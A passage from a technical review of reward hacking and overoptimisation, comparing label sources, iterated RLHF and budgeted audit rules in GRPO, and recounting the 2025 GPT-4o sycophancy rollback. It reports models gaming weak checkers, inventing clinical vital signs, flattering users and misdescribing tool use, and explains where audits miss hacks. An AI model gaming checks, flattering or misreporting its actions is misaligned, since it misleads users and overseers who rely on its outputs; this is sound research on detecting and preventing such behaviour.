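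Optimising against the original judge at β = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The table shows the error rate after labelling answers from three sources, for 58 questions with confirmed answers.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels | Draws needed to collect all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.4% | 33.5% | over 14,000 |
| Model optimised against the original judge | 22.7% | 4.8% | 1,055 |
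| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% | 450 |

Nearly all the labels on base-model samples went to correct answers, so the overrated wrong answers stayed overrated. About half of the envelope's labels went to wrong answers. When each answer was counted only once, 58 labels left the error at 36.9% with base-model samples and 19.4% with the envelope.

The saving would be smaller for a developer who used all the information in each label. When there are only two possible answers, marking one correct implies that the other is wrong, so 58 reviews would have been enough from any source. The experiment does not use this inference, so it is a good check of the mathematics but weak evidence about savings in practice.

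The number of labels also had to grow with the number of questions. On four separate sets of questions, the envelope needed about 4.4 labels per question to reduce the error to 1.7–2.7%. That would be too expensive for any developer with thousands of prompts, so a correction has to carry over from labelled outputs to unlabelled ones. The clinical experiment tests this, because its labels changed a general rubric.

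### Eight notes from a different source

Each arm of the clinical experiment had eight notes, taken from the same eight consultations. For the envelope arm, the researchers trained a model against the original judge for 64 updates and applied rejection sampling to its notes. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the sampled note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other exact readings. The original judge gave the note 18 points out of 18, while the reference model counted six invented values and rated the note's quality at 0.5.

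After 128 updates against the repaired judges, 19.8% of the notes in the base-model arm contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% in the envelope arm. Reference quality was 0.563 in the base-model arm and 0.658 in the envelope arm (difference 0.095, 95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The untrained model scored 0.651. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but training against the better judge produced no clear gain in quality over the untrained model.

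The benefit was smaller in a further check. The researchers kept one pair of rubrics and repeated the training twice, for 64 updates, with different random seeds. Of the 128 resulting notes in each arm, training with the envelope's rubric produced 10 severely fabricated notes, and training with the other produced 15. Chance in training may therefore explain part of the large difference in the main results.

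The editing model could also see the problem from the base-model notes. The base-model rubric printed in the paper already warned against inventing readings when the transcript said only that vital signs were normal. In all three runs, rubrics from base-model samples reduced or capped the score for invented vital signs, while rubrics from envelope samples gave the minimum score. The envelope's main effect in this experiment was therefore to show the editing model enough bad cases to justify a harsher penalty.

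The gold labels come from another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the rubrics. The researchers instructed Terra to count invented vital signs, so they knew which failure to look for when they designed the measurement. A physician might object to errors that neither model recognises. Some of the researchers worked at Abridge, which sells software for drafting clinical notes, so they know the problem well and have a commercial interest in solutions to it. The transcripts and code are public, so others can repeat the test.

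Dandapanthula and colleagues found a similar result with older models and a different reference, Claude Opus 4.8. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 0.81% before training and 22.1% after training on the original judge. It was 17.4% after a repair with base-model notes and 0.19% after a repair with envelope notes. Each figure comes from 1,600 notes but only one training run.

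### Labelling the optimised model's own outputs

A developer could skip the rejection step and label whatever the optimised model writes. The paper's appendix reports a test of this on clinical notes, with three runs of each method, 64 updates and eight labels per run.

| Source of the eight notes | Reference quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
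| Base model | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.7 |
| Model optimised against the original judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.6 |

The simpler method did at least as well. The researchers had adjusted the rejection step to accept about 80% of the notes, so 17 of the 24 notes chosen by each method were the same. Nearly all of the benefit came from training a model against the flawed judge and reading its output.

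These labels also help detect overoptimisation. When the researchers trained a model against the unrepaired judge, 15 of its 64 notes were severely fabricated. At that rate, eight random notes have an 88% chance of including at least one such note, compared with 12% for eight notes from the untrained model. Because the eight notes are a random sample of the optimised model's output, their average label also estimates the quality that training against the unrepaired judge would produce. Envelope samples don't directly provide this estimate. In the trivia test, about half of the envelope's answers were wrong, which matches neither the base model's error rate nor the optimised model's.

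The rejection step matters when the judge overrates several hacks by different amounts. In one simulation, the judge scored four bad outputs 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, the optimised model writes the first about 400 times as often as the second, because e^(2 × 3) is 403. Labelling that model's outputs corrected the score of the first hack but missed the others. Regret stayed above 3.4 after 64 labels, but fell below 0.2 with the envelope.

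The optimised model's outputs are also a poor choice when the judge underrates ordinary good outputs, because optimisation moves the model away from those outputs. Base-model samples are then the better source. The envelope covers both cases in theory, but the developer rarely knows in advance which one applies. Mixing base-model and optimised samples does not solve the problem of unequal hacks. In the simulation, it left the regret as high as labelling the optimised model's outputs alone.

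### Labelling in several rounds

A developer can look for hacks over several rounds, correcting the first, training again and labelling what the new model writes. In the example with four unequal hacks, each round would expose the next most overrated one. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new judgements on the latest model's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeating their own method to future work.

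Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this procedure over four rounds. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to provide gold preference labels for pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The model they trained had only 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, so the results may not carry over to current systems.

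After the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the methods that restarted each round from the original model kept it positive even that far out, including when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first round also used 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement did not come only from having more labels. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. But this method had 4,000 comparisons by the end, and the experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the base model's outputs. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra gain came from the source of the labels and how much from their number.

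Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data, but not its errors from ordinary noise. The remaining overoptimisation fits this prediction, but Wolf and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

They also found that restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's model, an overoptimised model was hard to recover, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. New labels repair the proxy but do not undo what the model has already learned, so a developer who finds a hack should usually retrain from an earlier model.

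Rounds can be much shorter. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared labelling only the base model's answers with switching to the latest model's answers after every 25,600 judgements or after every 64. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human judges, and the trained model had 9 billion parameters. The full method updates the proxy and the model after each batch and uses the proxy's uncertainty estimates to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched the result of 200,000 judgements on base-model answers, though this tenfold saving reflects several changes at once.

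Frequent relabelling alone did not keep training stable, and earlier versions of the continuous method collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which worked better than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

Labelling the latest outputs works because optimisation pushes the model towards the proxy's mistakes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) formalises this as a contest in which the model is trained to find outputs that the reward model misjudges, and the reward model then learns from them. Under certain conditions, once overoptimisation has set in, an ordinary training step towards higher proxy reward also moves the model towards such outputs.

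A cheaper alternative is to reuse existing labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights old comparisons towards the current model's outputs and retrains the proxy on them. It reports a higher final reward than standard training. Like importance sampling, this reweighting cannot detect a hack that appears in none of the old comparisons.

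### Labelling excellent outputs from stronger models

The rare outputs that a developer labels can also be unusually good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a proxy mainly needs to be accurate among the best outputs, because these dominate after training. Its calculation also uses the exponential tilt. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and training has moved the model 2 nats from the base model, about 86% of the trained model's outputs come from the top tenth of the proxy's ranking.

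In this theory, an output's proxy score depends only on its true quality. This leaves out many hacks, including the notes with invented readings. The errors it does cover can be mild. For example, if the proxy ranks the best tenth of outputs in reverse order and everything else correctly, even extreme optimisation gives an output at the 90th percentile of true quality.

The base model rarely writes excellent answers, so the researchers took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared the two answers that scored highest under that rubric and added criteria to separate them. In one case, two answers that diagnosed a dangerous blood clot near the brain tied on the first rubric. The revised rubric gave credit for saying that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer said.

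They trained Qwen3-8B-Base against these rubrics and, for comparison, against ordinary reward models trained on GPT-4.1's preferences. The table gives results on health questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a separate test with expert-written criteria.

| What the proxy learned from | Win rate | HealthBench score |
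|---|---|---|
| Reward model, base-model answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model, both kinds | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric, no answers | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric, one pair of answers from a weaker Gemini model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric, one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric, four pairs drawn from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

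Excellent answers helped the rubrics but made the ordinary reward model worse. Adding them to base-model answers raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing. A rubric is less prone to this problem because each criterion is an explicit statement about the content.

In longer training runs, the simpler rubrics led to an early peak and a rapid decline, while the rubrics built from several varied pairs delayed the decline to a late stage but did not prevent it. The refinement also improved the rubrics only modestly on hard comparisons. On pairs of good answers, the share ranked correctly rose from 40% to between 48% and 49%, counting ties as errors.

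GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences and judged the win rate, so only the HealthBench scores are an outside check. The method also used thousands of prompts with up to four comparisons each, far more than a physician could review. Outputs from a stronger model show what good answers look like, but they are less useful to a developer with only a few expert labels. The model in training may never make errors like the ones they contain, and they are unlikely to include the hacks that it will find.

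## Spending audits during reinforcement learning

Repairing a proxy helps only if the repair generalises to unlabelled outputs. A developer can instead leave the proxy unchanged and, during training, audit some of the outputs it accepts with gold checks. When an audit reveals a hack, the developer changes that output's reward before the next update.

Training needs some outside information. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a program that accepts or rejects each answer and wrongly accepts some. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are hacks in another, but the program gives the same verdicts in both. Training then passes through the same states and leaves the same log. A monitor that has only the log cannot tell the cases apart, and a rule that adjusts training from the log alone cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct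 answers. The agent that found hacking in training logs in an earlier experiment avoided this limit because it could also judge the quality of answers itself.

Moya and colleagues then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a small rule-following task, using a checker that examined only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited every accepted answer and used the verdicts to steer each update away from hacks, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

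They chose those audits at random. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask which accepted answers to check when the budget covers about a third of them, and what reward a caught hack should receive.

### Rewards within a group

Li and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for tasks that a program can check. For each prompt, the model writes a group of K answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

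advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The same reward can therefore change the model a lot or not at all. If every answer in a group passes, all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the model, even if some of the passes are hacks.

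Suppose the weak check, which is the proxy here, gives a reward of a to an answer that passes and b to one that fails. If k of the K answers pass, the group mean is b + (a − b)k/K, so each pass lies (a − b)(K − k)/K above it. The standard deviation is (a − b)√(k(K − k)/(K(K − 1))). In the ratio, a and b cancel:

advantage of a pass = √( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k) ).

For groups of 16, the formula gives these values.

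| Passes in the group, k | Advantage of each pass | Total over the group's passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A hack that is the only pass in its group gets nearly four times the reinforcement of a hack that shares its group with seven other passes. Eight passes in one group push the model harder in total than a lone pass does, but auditing them takes eight labels. Using those labels on eight lone hacks would remove a total advantage of 30, compared with 7.75 for the eight passes in one group.

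### Fewest passes first

Li and colleagues turn this into a rule they call low-pass budgeted audits. At each training step, they sort the groups by number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until they have checked a fraction p of all the passes in the batch. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, they audit it with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes, so the expected number of passes audited equals the budget.

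The obvious reward for a caught hack is b, the same as for any other failure. In one of the two environments, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5. For example, a group of 16 might contain four hacks and twelve failures, with all four hacks audited.

| Reward given to the four hacks | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (failure reward) | 0 | 0 |
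| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the failure reward, all sixteen answers score the same, so the group drops out of the update. This cancels the group's push towards hacking but does not offset the push from unaudited groups. The reflected penalty, 2b − a, is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it, so it reverses the group's push at full strength.

The failure reward can even leave a caught hack with a positive advantage. Malformed answers score 0 in this environment, so if one of the twelve failures is malformed, the group mean falls slightly below 0.5 and each caught hack gets an advantage of +0.25.

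The exact size of the penalty matters less when training divides by the standard deviation, because this removes the scale. In a group of hacks and ordinary failures, any reward below b then gives almost the same reversal. In a single run, a penalty of −0.25 instead of −2.5 also stopped the hacking.

The effect of the choice of groups depends on the choice of penalty. Suppose a batch has four groups of 16, with 1, 2, 8 and 13 passes, all of them hacks, and the budget is 8 labels for the 24 passes. The table gives the hacks' total advantage, averaged over any random choices in the plan.

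| Plan | Total advantage of the hacks |
|---|---|
| No audits | +22.7 |
| Most passes first, reflected penalty | +15.2 |
| Fewest passes first, failure reward | +9.0 |
| Each group with probability one third, reflected penalty | +7.6 |
| Fewest passes first, reflected penalty | −4.8 |

Only the last plan makes the total negative, so that the update discourages hacking overall. Li and colleagues divide this total by the group size and call the result the hack mass. They prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first gives the lowest expected hack mass among plans that audit whole groups, choose them only by number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof requires that a label's value never rises with the number of passes in its group. They also tested the rule on recorded batches, scoring each batch in two ways. It matched the best possible plan of this kind in 123 of 144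 cases and came very close in the others.

### Hacking under three ways of choosing

The first environment, from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, uses LeetCode programming problems. Some answers pass its weak check without solving the problem, and the gold check is the problem's real test suite. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 40 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, starting from a checkpoint where 24.2% of answers were hacks. They audited a third of the answers that passed the weak check (p = 0.33) and applied the reflected penalty.

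The next table gives the share of hacks in the last ten steps. Each audited design had three runs with different random seeds, and the unaudited design had one run.

| How the audits were chosen | Hacks in the last ten steps | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0 to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36 to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Single passes at random | 46 to 56% | about 2,650 |
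| No audits | 53% | 0 |

The low-pass rule removed hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many labels as the random designs, because the budget is a share of the passes and there are fewer passes once the hacks have gone. Hacking spread under the random designs, so they kept using labels to check it. In the first five steps, before the runs diverged, 55 to 63% of the low-pass labels revealed a hack, compared with 44 to 46% of the labels on randomly ordered groups.

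On 119 test problems the models had not trained on, hacks made up 0.1 to 0.3% of answers after low-pass audits and 49 to 62% after random group audits. The share of correct answers did not differ detectably, so a developer who measured only accuracy on this test would have missed the difference in hacking.

The choice of test problems also affects whether gold labels detect an exploit, because an answer that contains the exploit still passes the gold check if it solves the problem. On the easiest third of a larger set of held-out problems, the models trained with random group audits used the exploit in 98.6% of their answers, but only 1.9% of answers were hacks, because the models could solve those problems anyway. On the hardest third, 31.8% were hacks. Gold labels on easy problems would therefore have missed an exploit that appeared in nearly every answer.

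The reflected penalty mattered as much as the selection rule. In single runs that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, late hacking was 46% with the failure reward and 0.04% with the reflected penalty. Auditing every pass still left late hacking at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs with the failure reward, but eliminated it in all three runs with the reflected penalty.

Audits also need a minimum budget to work. Under the low-pass rule, auditing a tenth of the passes left late hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while auditing a fifth brought it below 0.3% in both. Multiplying the corrections by 3.1 made a tenth enough in one run, which used only 456 labels. A much heavier penalty at the same budget suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, and then the hacking returned.

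The second environment was *Countdown-Code*, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which an exact gold check takes almost no compute. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 32 prompts per step, with 8 answers to each, and audited 28% of the passes. At the start of this training, 25.4% of answers were hacks. In the one run that used random group order, the hacking rate late in training was 50%, compared with 0.08% under the low-pass rule, and test accuracy was 5.3 percentage points lower.

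Li and colleagues also tested Moya and colleagues' correction here. The original version made the model collapse within one step, and an adapted version, which is a different method, left late hacking at 65%. Success on the small rule-following task did not carry over.

### Predicting whether the audits will work

The hack mass can be used to forecast hacking. Li and colleagues used each run's starting checkpoint to sample answers to about 1,000 prompts, then calculated the hack mass under the planned audits. A negative value predicted that hacking would fall below 2% in the last ten steps, and a positive value predicted that it would stay at 10% or more. The forecast was right for 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded predictions in advance for 16 of the 39, and 13 of those were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%.

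This forecast predicts whether a given audit plan will stop hacking that is already under way, not when hacking will begin. The 39 runs provide fewer than 39 independent tests, because thirteen of them are the same five designs repeated with different seeds. Nobody has compared the forecast with a simpler one, such as predicting that random audits always fail.

The forecast also needs its own labels, because a developer must know which passes are hacks to calculate the hack mass exactly. One panel of 1,000 prompts in *Countdown-Code* contained 5,250 passes, nearly four times as many as the low-pass rule checked during a whole run. A developer with expensive labels would have to use a much smaller panel and accept a rougher forecast.

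Only the sign of the hack mass was informative. The researchers designed a rule that audits parts of groups and lowers the hack mass further than the low-pass rule does. In a LeetCode run that started from step 120 rather than step 80, with a fifth of the passes audited, the new rule kept the hack mass lower throughout but ended with 48% late hacking, compared with 31% for the low-pass rule. They could not establish the cause, but one candidate is noise, because when only part of a group is audited, chance determines which of several similar hacks is penalised.

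In that comparison, the low-pass rule also failed, with a budget that had been enough when starting from step 80. Starting later may be harder. Moya and colleagues show that hacks influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so hacking can reinforce itself. In their simplest simulation, correctness kept improving when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

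The rule also assumes that groups with few passes contain a good share of the hacks. In the runs with the failure reward, hacking spread until over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than eight randomly chosen groups.

### Unbiased corrections and their noise

The low-pass rule never corrects hacks in the groups it skips, so its updates are biased relative to those of a full audit. The standard remedy is to audit at random and weight each correction by the inverse of its sampling probability. In *Countdown-Code*, where a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8, a hack with a 0.28 probability of being audited would receive 1.2 − 2/0.28, or about −5.9, if audited. Its average reward over audited and unaudited cases would then be −0.8, as under a full audit.

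GRPO's division by the standard deviation spoils this. Suppose a group of eight has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. That hack's extreme reward inflates the standard deviation, so its advantage is only −2.42, while the three unaudited hacks get +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible random audits, the group's update slightly reinforces hacking, whereas a full audit would strongly discourage it. In a training run, the late hacking rate was 19% with the division and 0.8% without it.

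Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in a blog post titled *Audit the group, not the patch*, avoid the problem by correcting the advantages instead of the rewards. Their method audits a whole group with probability q and divides the resulting change in the group's advantages by q. On average, the corrected advantages equal those from a full audit, whether or not training normalises them.

Both unbiased methods reduced hacking in *Countdown-Code*, where Li and colleagues ran each three times with the same budget as the low-pass rule. The two methods differed in how well their final models solved 1,000 new problems. For comparison, the low-pass models from the second and third runs solved about 52%.

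| Compared with | Lead of the low-pass rule in accuracy, by run (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Single passes at random, reweighted rewards | +6.1, +11.8, +7.3 |
| Whole groups at random, reweighted advantages | +8.0, +11.5, +10.0 |
| Full audit, reflected penalty | −2.1, 0.0, +2.2 |

The low-pass rule came within about two points of a full audit using 28% of its labels. The unbiased methods target the same update as the full audit, so their shortfall must come from the randomness of the estimate. Some models gave answers so long that they hit the length limit, but letting them finish recovered almost none of the difference.

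In one further run, the researchers kept the unbiased group method but lowered the audit probability as the number of passes rose, with a minimum of 0.1. This recovered 6.8 points and left the model 1.2 points behind the low-pass rule. They don't know which part of the randomness causes the damage. In LeetCode, the uniform group method did about as well as the low-pass rule, but accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so the comparison could not have shown much.

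The selection rule could also be improved. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using gold labels where they would change a group's advantages most. It studies training without a checker, where the model's most common answer stands in for the correct one. The change can't be calculated before the label is collected, so the researchers train small classifiers to predict it from signals such as answer length and how much the answers agree. With gold labels for 20% of the prompts, this method beat training on the majority answers alone and came much closer to the results of training with every label.

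Li and colleagues tested an idealised version of this criterion that was given the gold labels in advance. It matched the low-pass rule on hacking and accuracy with 648 labels instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups where a label would have changed nothing. The low-pass rule labels many correct answers, because a group with few passes may come from a hard problem that the model sometimes solves.

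### Estimating and correcting need different audits

Sakib and colleagues give the opposite advice about which groups to audit first. They favour groups with more passes because this lowers the variance when a few audits are used to estimate the signal that the full test suite would give. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues measured the precision of such estimates on fixed records of coding agents' attempts, without training a model.

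The method from Sakib and colleagues accurately estimates what a full audit of existing outputs would have shown. Li and colleagues want to know which audits will stop the next update from rewarding hacks. An estimate can be precise overall but too noisy in the groups that drive learning, and a biased correction can still push the model in the right direction.

Estimation and correction favour auditing different groups. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the total number of hacks, and each group's passes are either all hacks or all correct. If the developer audits a group of k passes with probability q, the group's contribution to the variance of the estimate grows with k²/q, and the audit uses q·k labels on average. The variance is lowest for a given label budget when q is proportional to √k, so a group with nine passes should have three times the chance of being audited as a group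 with one. For correction, the table of advantages gives the reverse order, with groups that have fewer passes coming first.

Estimation does not always favour auditing groups with many passes, however. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the corrected advantages on their own data, the probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. If every pass in a group is a hack, the reflected penalty reverses the sign of every advantage, and the squares of these changes have the same sum for any k below K. Such groups therefore add equally to the variance when audited with the same probability, but those with fewer passes need fewer labels. The best plan for an estimate depends on the quantity being estimated and on how the hacks are spread.

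Audits chosen to correct training can give a biased estimate of the hacking rate. In the first five LeetCode steps, the low-pass labels would have overestimated the share of passes that were hacks, at 55 to 63% compared with 44 to 46% from the random group audits. If hacks move into groups with many passes, as they did under the failure reward, the low-pass labels will miss most of them and underestimate the rate.

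Reweighting by sampling probability removes such a bias only if every output has some chance of an audit. For this reason, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends randomised human audits as the default, with a known minimum probability for each case. The low-pass rule gives most crowded groups no chance of an audit, so reweighting cannot recover what they contain. The unbiased group method with a minimum probability of 0.1 allows reweighting, and it lost little accuracy in its single run. But the researchers set its probabilities using the panel of 5,250 checked passes, which they did not count in the budget.

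An arrangement that needs fewer random labels is to keep the low-pass rule and reserve a tenth of the labels for passes drawn at random from the groups it skips. The developer already knows the verdicts in the audited groups, so the random labels only have to represent the skipped ones. At the LeetCode budget, a tenth is about 135 labels over the run, which is enough to estimate a hacking rate near one half among the skipped groups with a standard error of roughly 0.04. The random labels are much less useful for confirming that hacking has stopped. The last ten steps would contribute about 34 of them, and even if all were clean, the true rate could still be as high as 9%.

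Li and colleagues did not face this difficulty, because they ran the gold check on every answer for measurement. Each run had 10,240 answers, more than seven times the number of labels they used for correction. They used those extra checks to measure the near-zero hacking rates they report.

### Conditions for using the rule

The experiments cover two coding environments, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and 40 steps of training that start after hacking has appeared. Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking returns later. They had to know the run was hacking before the audits began, so in practice someone must already have used gold labels to detect it.

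Both gold checks were programs that run in moments. If physicians did the checking instead, the roughly 1,350 labels in a LeetCode run would take about 225 hours at ten minutes each. Each step would also have to wait about 35 minutes on average for ten reviewers to finish its labels. The formulas assume a pass/fail proxy, so a judge that scores clinical notes on a continuous scale would need a different way to rank the groups.

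The method also treats the gold check as reliable. A hack that passes both checks keeps its full reward, and its advantage rises when the audit penalises the other responses in its group that passed the first check. Training would then favour hacks that the reviewers cannot recognise. For example, if one hack in a group of 16 passes the gold check and seven others fail it, the audit raises the first hack's advantage from 0.97 to about 2.2.

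## Failures the labels never reached

Gold labels reveal a failure only if someone labels an output that contains it and recognises what is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that had done well on its formal checks but withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chat assistant ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly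 users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably contributed, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI describes this as an early assessment, and neither post contains an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

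| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations, judged by people who know OpenAI's published principles for its models | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
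| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few testers' impressions, and it released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Other changes included giving more weight to hands-on testing and offering volunteers an early trial. In the first post, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

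### More ratings or different ones

A larger A/B test would probably not have caught the problem. The test's ratings came from the same kind of source as the new reward signal, so more ratings would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether it was deserved.

Several experiments have since found that people like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it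 gave the most useful advice.

Users may penalise objectivity more reliably than they reward flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an objective assistant scored lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47), but an assistant with no special instructions had the highest average satisfaction and trust.

User feedback also helped expose the GPT-4o problem once everyone had the update, which complicates the case against ratings. Neither post explains whether the ratings fell or people complained in words.

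A small number of labels could have caught the sycophancy if reviewers had been asked to look for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave undeserved praise or agreement in a tenth of its answers to personal questions. Reviewers who checked 30 of those answers for this behaviour would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one case. OpenAI is well placed to know the true rate, but its posts don't give it. The 30 labels would have worked only with the right prompts and instructions, but OpenAI could have foreseen both, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and its own principles discouraged it.

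### What a clean sample rules out

Sometimes nobody knows what failure to look for, and the developer has only a random sample in which the labels found no failures. If n independent labels are all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is the earlier rule, that finding a hack takes about 3/r labels when the hack rate is r, solved for the rate.

If reviewers label 300 outputs and find no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million outputs. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 labels with no failures, or 50,000 hours of review at ten minutes each. In best-of-N selection, a failure this rare can go unseen and hardly change average quality, but a single case may still be severe.

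Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, warns that the result depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, if reviewers recognise only a share s of the failures they read, the bound becomes 3/(s·n). With 300 clean labels, reviewers who recognise 30% of failures can rule out only failure rates above 3.3%.

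The labels also have to be independent. Suppose a developer labels ten outputs for each of 30 prompts, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails. The 300 labels then carry only as much information as 30, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound covers only the distribution the developer sampled. Clean labels on the base model's outputs are weak evidence about the trained model, and prompts may change from one year to the next. Even a representative sample gives little evidence about a small part of the distribution. If 2% of conversations ask for personal advice, 300 random labels include about six of them, and six clean labels rule out only failure rates above 39%. A model that flattered a third of the people who asked for advice would still show no failures in a random sample of 300 about 13% of the time.

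### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now takes much larger random samples before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

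They compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

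The audit would also have found one new failure before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues established this only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted it would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not remove.

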